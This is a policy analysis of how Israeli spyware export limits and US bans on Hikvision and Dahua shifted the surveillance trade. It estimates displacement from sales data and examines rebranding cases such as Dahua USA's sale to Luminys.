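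Under Israeli law, code is the hardest part of a firm to move abroad. A firm under DECA's supervision needs permission to export its attack software or its knowledge of weaknesses in phones. Its owners can close it and open another company abroad, but they must leave behind everything they developed in Israel. Defense Prime discussed buying assets from QuaDream, and any transfer of QuaDream's technology would have needed the defence ministry's approval.

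This obstacle matters less than it would for most software, because exploits stop working when Apple or Google repairs the weaknesses they use. The vendor then has to find or buy new ones, so a good researcher may be worth more than the old code. A customer also depends on the vendor after the sale. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) cites Amnesty International as saying that keeping Pegasus running requires close, continuing work with the buyer. If so, cancelling a permit can stop the next sale and also cause the spyware a government already owns to gradually stop working.

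Setting up the companies is the easy part. ICIJ found that Sara Hamou, Dilian's former wife and business partner, had sat on the boards of more than 20 companies connected to Dilian. In a lawsuit that was later settled, an earlier partner alleged that Dilian had moved assets through new companies in places including Ireland, Greece, Switzerland and the British Virgin Islands. A new legal entity can change which government the firm answers to and makes the seller harder to identify, without changing where the engineers work or who developed the code.

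Shipping through a third country may offer another route. A lawyer for a French company in the Intellexa alliance wrote that if surveillance equipment was combined with other goods and sent to another country first, the exporter did not have to declare the final user. Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria are on Israel's list of 37, so exporting to them is easier than exporting to Saudi Arabia. DECA requires a declaration from the buyer's government, presumably to stop such detours. The leaked files do not establish that any vendor used this route to get round the 2021 cut.

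### What the vendor counts show

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has published the nearest thing to a full count of spyware firms. Roberts and colleagues identified 49 vendors active at some point between 1992 and 2023, with eight in the Israeli group, six in the Italian and five in the Indian. The dataset also includes investors, holding companies and individuals, for a total of 435 people and organisations, 43.9% of them in the Israeli group.

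*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and raised the total to 561 entities. Most of the increase was not growth in 2024, since only 43 of the 130 additions were established that year. The other 87, including ten resellers in Mexico, were older entities missed in the earlier data. Only four of the 130 additions were vendors.

The data are poorly suited to counting closures after 2021. The first edition includes eight Israeli vendors but omits Nemesis, Wintego, Kela and Magen, four of the five firms that Haaretz reported as closed. When the researchers found no sign that a firm was either active or dissolved, they recorded it as active through 2024. Both choices are reasonable when company registers are poor, but they make the industry look more durable than it was. The dataset also puts BlueOcean in the Israeli group, although La Marea describes it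 as based in Singapore, so the data may miss a team's move from one country to another.

Israeli vendors were short-lived even in better times. In the first edition, the average time between a vendor's first registration and its latest record was 6.6 years. QuaDream lasted about seven years. The average includes firms that were still operating, so the average full lifetime must be longer. Even so, some firms would have closed without any change in licensing.

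The clearest movement in the data is of money. The number of US investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, ahead of Israel's 26 and Italy's 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. Each investor is counted equally, whether it bought a small stake or a whole company. Some of this money went into Israeli companies that stayed in Israel. AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon in late 2024, and Integrity Partners invested in Candiru in early 2025, even though Candiru was on the Entity List.

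Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or phone forensics tools between 2011 and 2023, 56 of them from firms based in Israel or connected to it. As the older European suppliers FinFisher and Hacking Team declined, governments turned to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, the developer of Predator. Feldstein and Kot count Cytrox as connected to Israel, so their figure of 56 includes sales that Israel's defence ministry never had the power to refuse.

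### NSO, Paragon and Corsight up to late 2026

NSO lost customers, staff and court cases, but neither the licence cut nor the US Entity List closed it. In 2025 an American court ordered it to pay $168 million in punitive damages for targeting WhatsApp's systems with Pegasus. Israel has resisted attempts to move the company. After the listing, the US defence contractor L3Harris tried to buy NSO, and the deal failed partly because Israeli officials objected.

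New revelations about NSO keep coming from countries not on the list, but they do not show that it still sells there. OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (July 2026) added an insider's account to the earlier evidence on Morocco. On 2 December Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that Pegasus's owner had full access to what the previous Polish government collected with it. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to Starks. Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in a case about surveillance under the previous government.

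NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio founded Dream in January 2023, months after stepping down as NSO's chief executive. Dream sells governments AI that detects cyberattacks and repairs weaknesses. The Next Web's *The man who built Pegasus now sells governments the antidote* describes Dream's expansion in Latin America, which includes markets Nemesis was not allowed to serve. A defensive product lets a vendor sell to such governments without a spyware licence, though it does not replace the surveillance they wanted to buy.

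Paragon sold only to democracies, a policy that Israel later imposed on other firms. In 2023 it was believed to have fifteen customers, reportedly including the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Calcalist reported that AE Industrial planned to pay $500 million for the company, rising to $900 million if Paragon met certain targets. Three days after news of the deal broke, Israel's defence ministry said that nobody had requested the approval the deal required. According to Ynet's *Espionage, targets and a scandal*, Paragon's guiding principle was not to be like NSO, but by early 2025 it faced allegations that customers had used its spyware against journalists and activists. Graham and colleagues name Italy's government as one that did so. Italy is on the list of 37, so limiting sales to democracies reduced the number of possible abusers but did not eliminate abuse.

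Israel is making defence exports easier in general. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee approved the first stage of a licensing reform, which shortens the wait for marketing licences and prepares for wider exemptions later, according to ANI's *Israel Streamlines Defence Export Licensing Reform* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year* reports that by late November DECA had processed about 16,000 marketing licence applications during the year. Europe accounted for 44% of them and Asia for 36%. These figures cover everything from missiles to software. Neither article mentions the cyber list, so neither shows that Israel has restored any of the 65 countries, though wider exemptions could eventually do so.

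We can learn little about Israeli face recognition from the list. Corsight, whose software the National Physical Laboratory tested on London footage, is Israeli, as was AnyVision before it changed its name. The reports on the 2021 cut cover hacking and interception tools but do not mention face matching. Even if DECA did apply the list to Corsight, British police could buy its software both before and after the cut, because Britain is on the list.

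### How much of the lost trade moved

The displacement rate is probably negative for the firms that closed. Suppose a firm earns 80 a year from countries that drop off the list and 40 from countries that stay on it. It cannot pay its staff out of 40, so it closes. The rule directly removes 80 in sales, and the closure removes the other 40, so displacement is −40, or −50% of the 80. Something like this may have happened to QuaDream. The Citizen Lab linked QuaDream's spyware to the governments of Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, and both countries were still on the list when the company closed.

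The surviving firms also provide no documented case of displacement. Paragon had planned its Western sales before the cut, and NSO was shrinking. No named firm is reported to have left Israel because of the cut and kept its old customers. Such firms may exist, since Haaretz suspected that some closures were really moves, and Recorded Future (2025) considers the publicly visible spyware cases only a fraction of the total. But a firm that moved secretly would still have had to leave its Israeli code behind or take it out illegally.

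More of the trade passed to other suppliers. Intellexa alone had customers in at least five of the 65 countries to which Israel stopped licensing exports, and ICIJ found it active again after two rounds of American sanctions in 2024. Five is a low minimum because it covers only one vendor, whose customers became public. But it overstates the effect of the cut if any of those governments were already buying from Intellexa.

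Most likely, the Israeli firms lost most of this business outright, rivals abroad took over a substantial but unknown part of it, and the firms themselves moved very little. By April 2023 the industry had laid off hundreds of people, but only dozens were thought to have gone abroad. Those dozens included some of the best researchers, however, and Israel cannot use export licences to stop a person from taking a job in Spain.

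## Where Chinese camera makers sold after the United States shut them out

In 2018 the US Congress voted to stop federal agencies from buying equipment made by Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. That year the company's sales outside China were 14.2 billion yuan. By 2025 it had largely left the United States, but its foreign sales had reached 34.3 billion yuan. The loss of the American market can explain about a third of that growth at most, and probably explains much less. The United States had provided only about a twentieth of Hikvision's revenue, and sales in other foreign countries were growing fast before the ban.

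According to DW's *China's surveillance tech* (2023), Hikvision and its smaller rival Dahua had more than a third of a world market worth about $35 billion in 2021, and the Chinese government owns part of both. For years, China had kept most foreign camera makers out of its own market.

### What each restriction stopped

| Date | Measure | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | US procurement ban, passed a year earlier | Federal agencies buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment |
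| October 2019 | US Entity List | Anyone supplying the two companies with US goods or technology without a licence |
| August 2020 | Second stage of the procurement ban | Federal agencies hiring contractors that use the equipment |
| November 2022 | Order of the US communications regulator, the FCC | Approval of new models, which they need before anyone can import or sell them |
| November 2022 | British government instruction | New installations of such Chinese cameras at sensitive government sites |
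| February 2023 | Australian government decision | Continued use in government buildings |
| June 2025 | Canadian government order | Hikvision's business in Canada |

The FCC's order came closest to a supply ban, but models the FCC had already approved could stay on sale. DW therefore overstated the restrictions when it said the United States had banned sales and imports "altogether". After a national security review, Canada closed Hikvision's local company and told federal bodies to stop buying the cameras, but other Canadians could keep using them. The Canadian order came in mid-2025, too late to have much effect on the sales figures below.

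The Entity List cut Chinese camera makers off from suppliers rather than customers. Hikvision's inventory nearly doubled in value in 2019, from 5.7 to 11.3 billion yuan, as one would expect if the company was hoarding parts. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in the industry ranking *Security 50* (2025), said that the large Chinese vendors have since switched to Chinese-made components and that US chip controls have had little effect on them.

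The procurement ban reduced Hikvision's US sales before it took effect. According to IPVM's *US Government Ban of Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei Takes Effect Now* (2019), nobody in the industry expected such a ban until an amendment to a House bill in May 2018. Hikvision's US sales began to fall in the second half of that year. The company did not sell directly to the federal government, but its partners did, and other large customers were wary of a brand the government had banned.

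Hikvision also admitted in 2019 that its attempt to sell more expensive cameras had made little progress in many countries because of "non-market factors". IPVM takes this to mean that the US ban had caused problems in other countries too. If so, the ban reduced sales in some countries that had no restrictions of their own, rather than shifting sales to them.

### Hikvision's sales at home and abroad

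| Year | China (billion yuan) | Overseas (billion yuan) | Overseas growth | Overseas share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29.66 | 12.24 | | 29.2% |
| 2018 | 35.65 | 14.19 | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| 2019 | 41.42 | 16.24 | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| 2020 | 45.80 | 17.70 | 9.0% | 27.9% |
| 2021 | 59.43 | 21.99 | 24.2% | 27.0% |
| 2022 | 56.89 | 26.28 | 19.5% | 31.6% |
| 2023 | 60.37 | 28.97 | 10.2% | 32.4% |
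| 2024 | 60.60 | 31.89 | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| 2025 | 58.22 | 34.29 | 7.5% | 37.1% |

These figures come from Hikvision's annual reports and results announcements, including Hikvision (2019) for the first two years, Hikvision (2023) for 2022, the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) for 2023 and 2024, and the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) for the last year. The overseas figure for 2020 is calculated from the growth Hikvision announced for 2021.

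In its press release on the 2025 results, Hikvision (2026) gave a lower overseas figure of 27.22 billion yuan, or 29.42% of total revenue. This figure covers only the main business, mostly cameras, recorders and access control, and excludes foreign sales by eight newer businesses, whose products include home cameras, robots and car electronics. The main business is the better measure of surveillance sales, and its foreign sales grew more slowly than the broader total, by 8.4% in 2024 and 4.7% in 2025. The table uses the broader figure because it is available for years before the ban. Neither figure separates cameras that use AI from ordinary ones.

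Hikvision's overseas share of sales fell every year from 2017 to 2021 because its sales in China were growing faster. The share then rose by ten percentage points in four years, mainly because sales in China had stopped growing. Overseas growth was slowing for most of that time, so the rise does not by itself show that Hikvision replaced the United States with other foreign customers.

The yearly growth rates also show no clear effect from the ban. Overseas growth slowed in 2019 and again in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted trade. It jumped to 24.2% in 2021, but sales in China rose by nearly 30% that year, so the most likely cause is a recovery that helped the company everywhere. The two markets first diverged in 2022, when overseas sales rose by a fifth and sales in China fell by 4%. The FCC's order came in November of that year, too late to explain much of the difference.

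Dahua's results are harder to use because its total revenue includes China and doesn't show what happened to its foreign sales. That total was 23.7 billion yuan in 2018. *Security 50* puts Dahua's 2024 sales at $4.48 billion, or about 32 billion yuan, so the company grew by roughly 36% in six years while Hikvision grew by 86%. In the risk section of its *2020 Annual Report* (2021), Dahua Technology warned of trade protection in the more than 100 countries and regions where it sold. After Dahua had given up its American business, Memoori's *Dahua Navigating 60% Profit Decline and Strategic Shift After US Divestiture* counted 69 overseas subsidiaries and offices and sales in over 180 countries, but the longer list of countries is little evidence of how much the company sells in each.

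### Which regions grew, and who bought

Hikvision runs its foreign business through four regional divisions, for Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Africa, Europe, and the Americas. Its revenue tables combine them into one overseas total, so most of the evidence on sales by region comes from statements by people in the industry.

Statements from Hikvision and an analyst at Omdia suggest that the company's business shifted from the United States to developing countries. Hikvision's US arm was still describing "challenges" in April 2021, but by 2025 the Omdia analyst said the company had gradually left the US market. In its 2025 annual report, Hikvision wrote of rapid growth in developing countries. Allen Tang, a vice-president of its international business, told *Security 50* that demand was strong in the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific. None of these sources gave figures,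 so it is impossible to check whether sales in Latin America, for instance, grew faster as American sales fell.

DW reports that the company sought business in Latin America by lending or giving governments equipment to try out. It also supplied equipment to detect infections during the pandemic, opened an assembly site in Brazil and bought a large Mexican security company. Governments across the region were already expanding video surveillance, and analysts expected the market to grow by more than 13% a year.

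Public tenders would show only part of this trade. Hikvision reports that it does more than 30% of its international business without a distributor, so distributors handle up to 70%. They resell the cameras to installers, shops and householders as well as to public bodies, and Hikvision may not know who the final user is. No customer provided as much as 0.5% of the company's revenue in 2025. Its factories handled an average of 10,000 orders a day, typically for about 40 units each. A buyer as visible as Herta's railway customer in India is therefore unusual for Hikvision. Import records would cover more of the trade, but they would usually name the distributor, not the final user.

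### Estimating the displacement

The displacement formula compares Hikvision's extra sales in other foreign countries with its lost American sales. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits USA Sales Falling* put the United States at about 5% of the company's revenue. At that share, Hikvision's 2018 sales were roughly 2.5 billion yuan in the United States and 11.7 billion in other foreign countries.

Suppose American sales had fallen to zero by 2025, so that the whole 34.3 billion yuan came from elsewhere. Suppose also that, without the bans, sales in the United States and in other foreign countries would have grown at the same rate. The result then depends on that rate:

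| Assumed yearly growth without the bans | Expected 2025 sales outside China and the US (billion yuan) | Actual minus expected (billion yuan) | Lost US sales (billion yuan) | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25.9 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 153% |
| 14% | 29.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 80% |
| 16% | 33.1 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 17% |
| 18% | 37.3 | −3.0 | 7.9 | −38% |

At 16% growth, for example, actual sales were 1.2 billion yuan higher than expected, which gives a displacement rate of 17% (1.2 ÷ 7.0). Changing the assumed growth by one percentage point moves the displacement rate by about 30 points. This is because the lost market was small compared with the others, so a slight error in the forecast for the rest of the world can be as large as the whole American business.

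In 2018, the year before the procurement ban applied, Hikvision's overseas sales grew by 15.9% even though its American sales fell. If American sales were 2.5 billion yuan that year, they were higher in 2017, so sales in other foreign countries must have grown by at least 20%. At that pace, they would have reached 41.9 billion yuan by 2025, far more than Hikvision actually sold, so displacement would be strongly negative.

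Few companies of Hikvision's size grow by 20% a year for seven years. Omdia estimates that the video surveillance market outside China grew by 7.5% in 2024. If Hikvision's growth had slowed evenly from 20% in 2019 to 7.5% in 2025, expected sales would be 28.7 billion yuan and the displacement rate about 92%. This seems to be strong evidence of displacement only if newer businesses, including robots and home cameras, are counted. The main business sold only 27.2 billion yuan abroad in 2025. If the newer businesses had almost no foreign sales in 2018, the same forecast gives a rate of about −24% without them.

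Exchange rates add to the uncertainty. A dollar was worth about 6.6 yuan in 2018 and 7.1 in 2025. If Hikvision had priced all its foreign sales in dollars, this change alone would have added about 2.5 billion yuan to the 2025 figure, as much as the company sold in the United States in 2018. Many of its customers pay in other currencies, some of which fell against the dollar, so the effect was probably smaller. The calculation also leaves out sales Hikvision lost in Britain, Australia and other allied countries.

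The maximum contribution of displacement to sales growth is easier to establish than the displacement rate. Sales outside China and the United States rose by about 22.6 billion yuan between 2018 and 2025. If Hikvision had replaced every yuan it lost in America, displacement would account for 2.5 billion yuan of that increase, assuming American sales would otherwise have stayed flat, or about 7 billion, assuming they would have grown by 16% a year. That is between 11% and 31% of the increase. A displacement rate above 100%, as in the first row of the table, would mean that the company gained more from the bans than it lost, but it is more likely that the forecast was too low. At least two thirds of the growth therefore probably had other causes.

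### Camera makers that faced no ban

An unrestricted competitor's sales would give a better forecast than an assumed growth rate. *Security 50* ranks Sweden's Axis and South Korea's Hanwha Vision among the ten largest security companies, and Hanwha was also among the ten fastest-growing in 2024. But both could sell to Americans who no longer wanted Chinese cameras, so the ban may have raised their total sales. A fair comparison would need their sales outside China and the United States for several years before and after 2018.

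IPVM reports that some companies that had sold Hikvision or Dahua products turned to two other Chinese makers, Uniview and TVT, while the American company Honeywell promoted a new line made by Vivotek, from Taiwan. The ban led these American buyers to change suppliers, but those that chose Uniview or TVT still bought from China.

Hikvision's main business sold 24.0 billion yuan abroad in 2023 and about 26.0 billion in 2024, an increase of about 8%. Omdia estimates that the market outside China grew by 7.5% in 2024, and Novaira, another research firm, estimates 4.9%. At those rates, Hikvision would have sold about 0.2 billion or 0.8 billion yuan less than it did. So it grew slightly faster than the market, even though the market included the United States. The comparison is rough because it covers only one year, long after the first bans, and a good product or a low price could also explain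 the gap.

### Low prices and a weak market in China

Hikvision's equipment can cost as little as a tenth of what its competitors charge, according to a report by the digital rights group Access Now that DW cites. Mike Jude, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told DW that the company's ties to the Chinese government raise doubts about whether it competes fairly. Cheap cameras would attract buyers in poorer countries whatever the United States did. But a company that had lost an important market might also cut prices to sell more elsewhere, which would be displacement.

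Profit margins can help tell these explanations apart. Hikvision's gross margin overseas, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods and services, fell from about 48.8% in 2017 to 44.9% in 2018. That fits a company under pressure to discount, and IPVM counted five "flash sales" at one US distributor in the first quarter of 2019 alone. But by 2025 the margin was back up to 46.5%, slightly higher than in China. Hikvision therefore doesn't seem to have been selling unwanted stock abroad at a loss, and its low prices more likely reflect low costs, which its large home market helps keep down. Some of the increase in the margin may come from a different mix of products or a weaker yuan.

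The slump at home gave Hikvision a stronger reason to seek foreign customers than the loss of the United States did. Omdia found that the Chinese market shrank by 9.6% in 2024, its third year of decline, because of a property slump and tight public budgets. Hikvision's sales to police and other public bodies in China fell from 16.1 billion yuan in 2022 to 12.9 billion in 2025. Its sales to small and medium-sized businesses there fell by 3.2 billion yuan in 2025 alone. Each of these declines was larger than the company's entire American business in 2018.

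In its 2024 annual report, Hikvision cited both a difficult business climate at home and "severe repression in some foreign countries". It promised to spend more on overseas marketing and to raise the share of revenue from abroad. Even if this effort increased foreign sales, it would be impossible to tell from the figures how much of the effort was a response to American policy and how much to weak demand from Chinese cities. Weak demand is the more likely explanation for the years since 2022, because the losses at home were larger.

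### Expansion that began before the ban

Hikvision was already expanding in poorer countries. Vision Systems Design's *Hikvision reports strong growth for first half of 2018* (2018) reports that the company opened more than ten overseas offices in the first six months of that year. The amendment that led to the ban appeared only in May, so the company must have planned most of these offices before then. During 2018 it set up subsidiaries in Mexico, Panama, Peru, Pakistan and Israel, built a factory in India and, according to Hikvision, won major projects there. Its spending on sales rose by a third, which it attributed to a better sales network and more staff.

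This expansion was also part of a longer change in how Hikvision sold abroad. In its 2021 annual report, the company describes moving from simple exporting to regional centres, and then to local sales teams with a separate strategy for each country. It had 44 overseas branches at the end of 2018 and 66 by 2021, though the later figure includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The ban may have prompted some of the increase, but Hikvision was already opening branches at this pace and would probably have continued without it.

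The best evidence for displacement is a sentence in Hikvision's *FY2022 Financial Report*, which says that conditions in "certain regions" had deteriorated and that the company would adjust its marketing resources according to business opportunities. In effect, Hikvision told investors that it would move effort from worse markets to better ones, and it had no obvious reason to invent this. But Hikvision did not name the regions, and the passage may not refer to the United States, since Russia had invaded Ukraine that year.

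Hikvision could have spent its American advertising budget in Brazil, but its American sales staff would have been harder to redeploy because they knew American customers, and it had begun laying some of them off in autumn 2018. The company was also adding factories, and it produced 277 million units in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2018. It could therefore have supplied new customers in Mexico or Pakistan while keeping its American ones, so most of its growth in poorer countries would probably have happened without the ban.

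## Selling under another name

In early December 2026 Hikvision confirmed that it is leaving the American camera market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). Americans may still buy cameras that Hikvision makes, because other companies have long sold Hikvision and Dahua equipment under their own brands. IPVM keeps a directory of these companies for each maker. Sales that continue under another brand have not been displaced, since the product still goes to the country that restricted it. They also mean that the maker lost less business to the ban than sales under its own name suggest.

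### Four practices that people call rebranding

| Practice | What changes | What can stay the same | Does a ban on the old company still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The brand on the product | The maker, hardware and software | Yes, if the rule covers whoever made the product |
| Selling off a subsidiary | The owner | The products and the customers | Yes for products the old parent makes; for the subsidiary, it depends on the rule |
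| Moving the business into a new company | The legal entity | The staff, technology and owners | Only if the rule covers affiliates or successors |
| Renaming | The name | Everything else | Yes |

Relabelling is common and often harmless. Honeywell also sells relabelled Vivotek cameras, which US agencies may buy because Vivotek has no connection to Hikvision or Dahua. Buyers can easily be mistaken about which relabelled cameras are banned. In the comments under IPVM's *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020), a reader who believed Vivotek was banned asked whether that ruled out all Honeywell products.

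One well-documented case of relabelling involves doorbell cameras from Eken, a foreign company that was not on any US list of banned makers. The FCC's approval rules cover most devices that give off radio waves, and certified models carry an FCC ID. If the design stays the same, another company can sell a certified device under its own brand without new tests and obtain its own ID for it. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports that an FCC commissioner began to investigate after security researchers revealed in February 2024 that hackers could watch video from Eken's cameras. Twelve days later, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new IDs for doorbell cameras that were "electrically identical" to Eken's, through a filing that Eken employees had signed.

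The FCC considers this an abuse of the procedure to evade enforcement, and the timing and signatures support that view. They don't show who owned Converge Beauty, which could have been a front or a reseller that left the paperwork to its supplier. The FCC later proposed fining Eken about $730,000 for false statements about its agent in the United States, not for the relabelling.

The sales of Lorex, a budget camera brand, show how hard it is to infer a motive from a change of owner. The American company FLIR bought Lorex in 2012 for $60 million and later sold it to Dahua for $29 million, although Lorex had brought in $140 million in revenue the year before. SEN's *FLIR Unloads Lorex to Dahua for $US29 Million* reports that FLIR wanted to concentrate on infrastructure and large companies, an ordinary business reason. At the end of 2022, Dahua agreed to sell Lorex to Skywatch, a Taiwanese company,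 for $72 million, according to *Dahua Technology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The FCC had just issued its order against approving new Dahua models.

In IPVM's *Dahua Remains Fully Committed To The US Market*, Dahua called the timing "entirely coincidental" and said it intended to operate in the US for many years. About a year later, it agreed to sell its remaining American subsidiary. The sale doesn't prove the statement was false, since plans can change, but a company trying to keep its dealers would have said the same thing whether or not it planned to stay.

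Moving a business into a new company is harder to trace, because the old company may stop trading. The interception business of the French firm Amesys passed to a successor, Nexa, which worked alongside a sales company in Dubai. There are similar questions about Intellexa's network of companies. To show that such a move avoided a licence, an investigator would have to establish where the engineers worked and which country the product left, since a contract signed in Dubai can still involve an export from France.

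Renaming is the easiest of the four to trace, since companies usually announce it. The Israeli face-matching company AnyVision became Oosto, and Sandvine has also changed its name. The legal entity normally survives, along with its debts and any restrictions on it. A new name can still help a company with a bad reputation, because buyers who search for that name will find less of the old coverage. But companies also change names when they merge or launch new products, so a name change after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal was the reason.

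### How investigators connect two names

In the United States, approval filings are a good place to start tracing rebranded equipment because many are public. A shared FCC ID shows that two brands are linked, but if the second brand obtains its own ID, the FCC receives no statement connecting the two companies. If one model then turns out to be unsafe, the FCC has no quick way to find the identical ones.

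Shared software can reveal links between brands that don't appear in the filings. Consumer Reports, which the FCC cites, found seemingly identical doorbell cameras sold under the names Eken, Tuck, Fishbot and Rakeblue, all controlled by the same app. A shared app alone is only a clue, because unrelated makers can license the same software. The evidence is much stronger when the hardware also matches.

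A camera and the chip inside it may come from different companies. IPVM noted in 2020 that many cheaper cameras ran on chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. Finding a HiSilicon chip in a camera therefore does not show that Hikvision or Dahua built the camera, though it can be enough to bring the camera under a ban that covers components.

Company registers, annual reports and old versions of websites can show who owned a business and when. Shared addresses and staff can suggest that two companies are connected, but a shared address may belong to an agent who represents hundreds of firms. A signature on an official filing is better evidence, because it shows that a particular person acted for the company.

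Regulators also depend on luck to catch false claims about where a product was made. In July 2026 the FCC accused Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming that its drones were made in the United States. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules did not require, and the assembler denied having built the drones.

### From Dahua USA to Luminys

Dahua's sale of its American subsidiary is unusually well documented. Citing Dahua's annual report, Lee (2024) writes in *In the News* that Dahua signed an agreement on 3 January 2024 to sell Dahua Technology USA for $15 million to Central Motion Picture USA, part of a Taiwanese film company. The sale was completed within a few weeks according to Lee, or at the end of March according to the FCC.

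According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dahua Technology selling off North American business*, a letter from Dahua USA told dealers that the buyer was Luminys, a "reputable" manufacturer from Taiwan. The Register, however, found that Luminys was a small Californian company that rented out and resold lighting equipment. Emails to dealers also carried the name of Foxlink, a larger Taiwanese manufacturer that had become a 13.6% shareholder of Luminys in 2015. These links were reason to suspect at this point that Foxlink was behind the purchase, but they were not proof, because a stake of that size does not give control.

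In a February 2025 filing, reported in Communications Daily's *Luminys Seeks More Time to Address FCC Covered List Complaint* (2025), Luminys itself called Foxlink its majority shareholder and denied any past or present corporate relationship with Dahua in China "or any Dahua-affiliated entities". But Dahua USA had told the FCC in May 2024 that it had become an affiliate of Luminys, and earlier in February 2025 Luminys's website had presented Dahua USA as a fully integrated part of the company. By June the website no longer mentioned Dahua.

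SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC orders Luminys to justify equipment authorizations amid national security concerns* reports that Luminys continued to offer equipment that Dahua had developed and made, even after Dahua USA's owner sold the company. Luminys could answer that Dahua USA stopped being a Dahua affiliate with that sale.

The FCC's case concerned something else, a solar-powered trailer that Luminys had got approved in October 2024. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and it does not approve equipment from companies on the list or their affiliates. The FCC's *Second Order to Show Cause* (2025) set out its provisional reasoning:

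1. The list names "Dahua Technology Company". Dahua USA had made the filings required of listed companies, so the FCC treated it as listed in its own right, whoever owned it.
2. Foxlink's group now owned both Dahua USA and Luminys, which made the two affiliates.
3. Foxlink also owned the company that built the trailer, so that company was an affiliate of Dahua USA too.
4. The trailer therefore came from an affiliate of a listed company, and the FCC should not have approved it.

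None of these steps requires Dahua in China to have designed or built any part of the trailer. The buyer had acquired a company on the restricted list, and the restriction then extended to the rest of the buyer's group. This is a severe reading of the rule, and it would discourage a genuine buyer as much as a front for the old owner.

The case ended without a ruling on that reasoning. In December 2025, Dahua USA filed to dissolve. Luminys told the FCC that it had finished selling Dahua-branded products and would fill no orders for them after the end of the year. The FCC's *Order* (2026) of 20 January restored Luminys's approvals and closed the case.

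The documents support the conclusion that Dahua gave up ownership but kept an outlet in the United States for about 21 months, from the end of March 2024 to December 2025. They do not show that Dahua secretly controlled the buyer. It is also unclear how far Luminys has separated from Dahua technically, because the closing order is based on the dissolution and the end of Dahua-branded sales and does not cover who writes the software in Luminys's current cameras.

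### Rules on affiliates, relabelled goods and components

US regulators have extended their bans several times to cover these practices:

| Rule | What it reaches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban, 2018 | Affiliates, relabelled equipment, and systems in which banned equipment is an essential part | In force |
| FCC ban on new approvals, 2022 | Equipment made by listed companies and their affiliates, whatever the brand | In force |
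| FCC ban on importing and marketing older models, June 2026 | Hikvision and Dahua models approved before the 2022 rules, for certain uses | Adopted, while Hikvision challenges the procedure behind it in court |
| FCC component rule, July 2026 | Devices that contain chips and similar parts from listed companies | In force since 13 October |
| FCC disclosure rules on relabelling, July 2026 | Every company that helped to produce a device, and identical models | Proposed |
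| Affiliates rule for the Entity List, September 2025 | Companies at least 50% owned by listed firms | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The 2018 ban already covered relabelled cameras, but it relies on contractors to find and report them. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry", which need not include an audit. IPVM describes a hypothetical subcontractor who installs relabelled Hikvision cameras at a contractor's headquarters without saying so. The contractor could lose all its federal work over cameras it did not know were Hikvision's. This risk gives contractors a strong reason to ask questions, though they may not get honest answers.

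The component rule also applies to equipment for private buyers. The FCC now refuses to approve another maker's device if it contains a listed company's "logic-bearing" hardware, such as processors or wireless modules, and the FCC would refuse the device if that company had made all of it. The FCC argues that someone who tampers with a chip can undermine all the software that runs on it, and that antivirus programs generally can't detect this. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that the FCC first used the rule on 22 October, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with HiSilicon chips. *Covered List Roundup*, a bulletin from the law firm Wiley, points out that manufacturers have no central list of companies whose parts can trigger the ban.

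The FCC has not settled what counts as producing a device. Its current guidance includes any company with substantial responsibility for a major stage of production, including design. Eagle Electronics, an American firm that makes communication modules, objects that this could stop US companies from taking over a foreign design and making it secure. It wants an exception for cases where an American company has exclusive control of the design and the software updates. Telit Cinterion, another module maker, wants a broader definition that includes anyone who controls the updates or holds the cryptographic keys. Both firms treat control of the software as important, and a new label or owner does not by itself change who controls it.

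The FCC also required companies on its list to submit the names of their affiliates by 8 March 2023. Dahua's Chinese parent did so on 22 September 2025, two and a half years late and after an investigation had begun. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed a penalty of $188,491, which is the most the law allows for a single failure but trivial for a company with Dahua's sales. Fines can accumulate at up to $25,132 a day, so a company can reach the maximum on the eighth day and pay nothing more for keeping its affiliates hidden after that.

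The affiliates rule for the Entity List deals with what listed companies can buy. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US export control agency, added together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed firm held 30% of a company and another held 25%, the company would need a licence for US technology, as the two firms do. The agency suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after publishing it. During the suspension, the restrictions apply to a listed firm's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months. Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered Dahua USA through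 its former parent, which had sold its entire stake.

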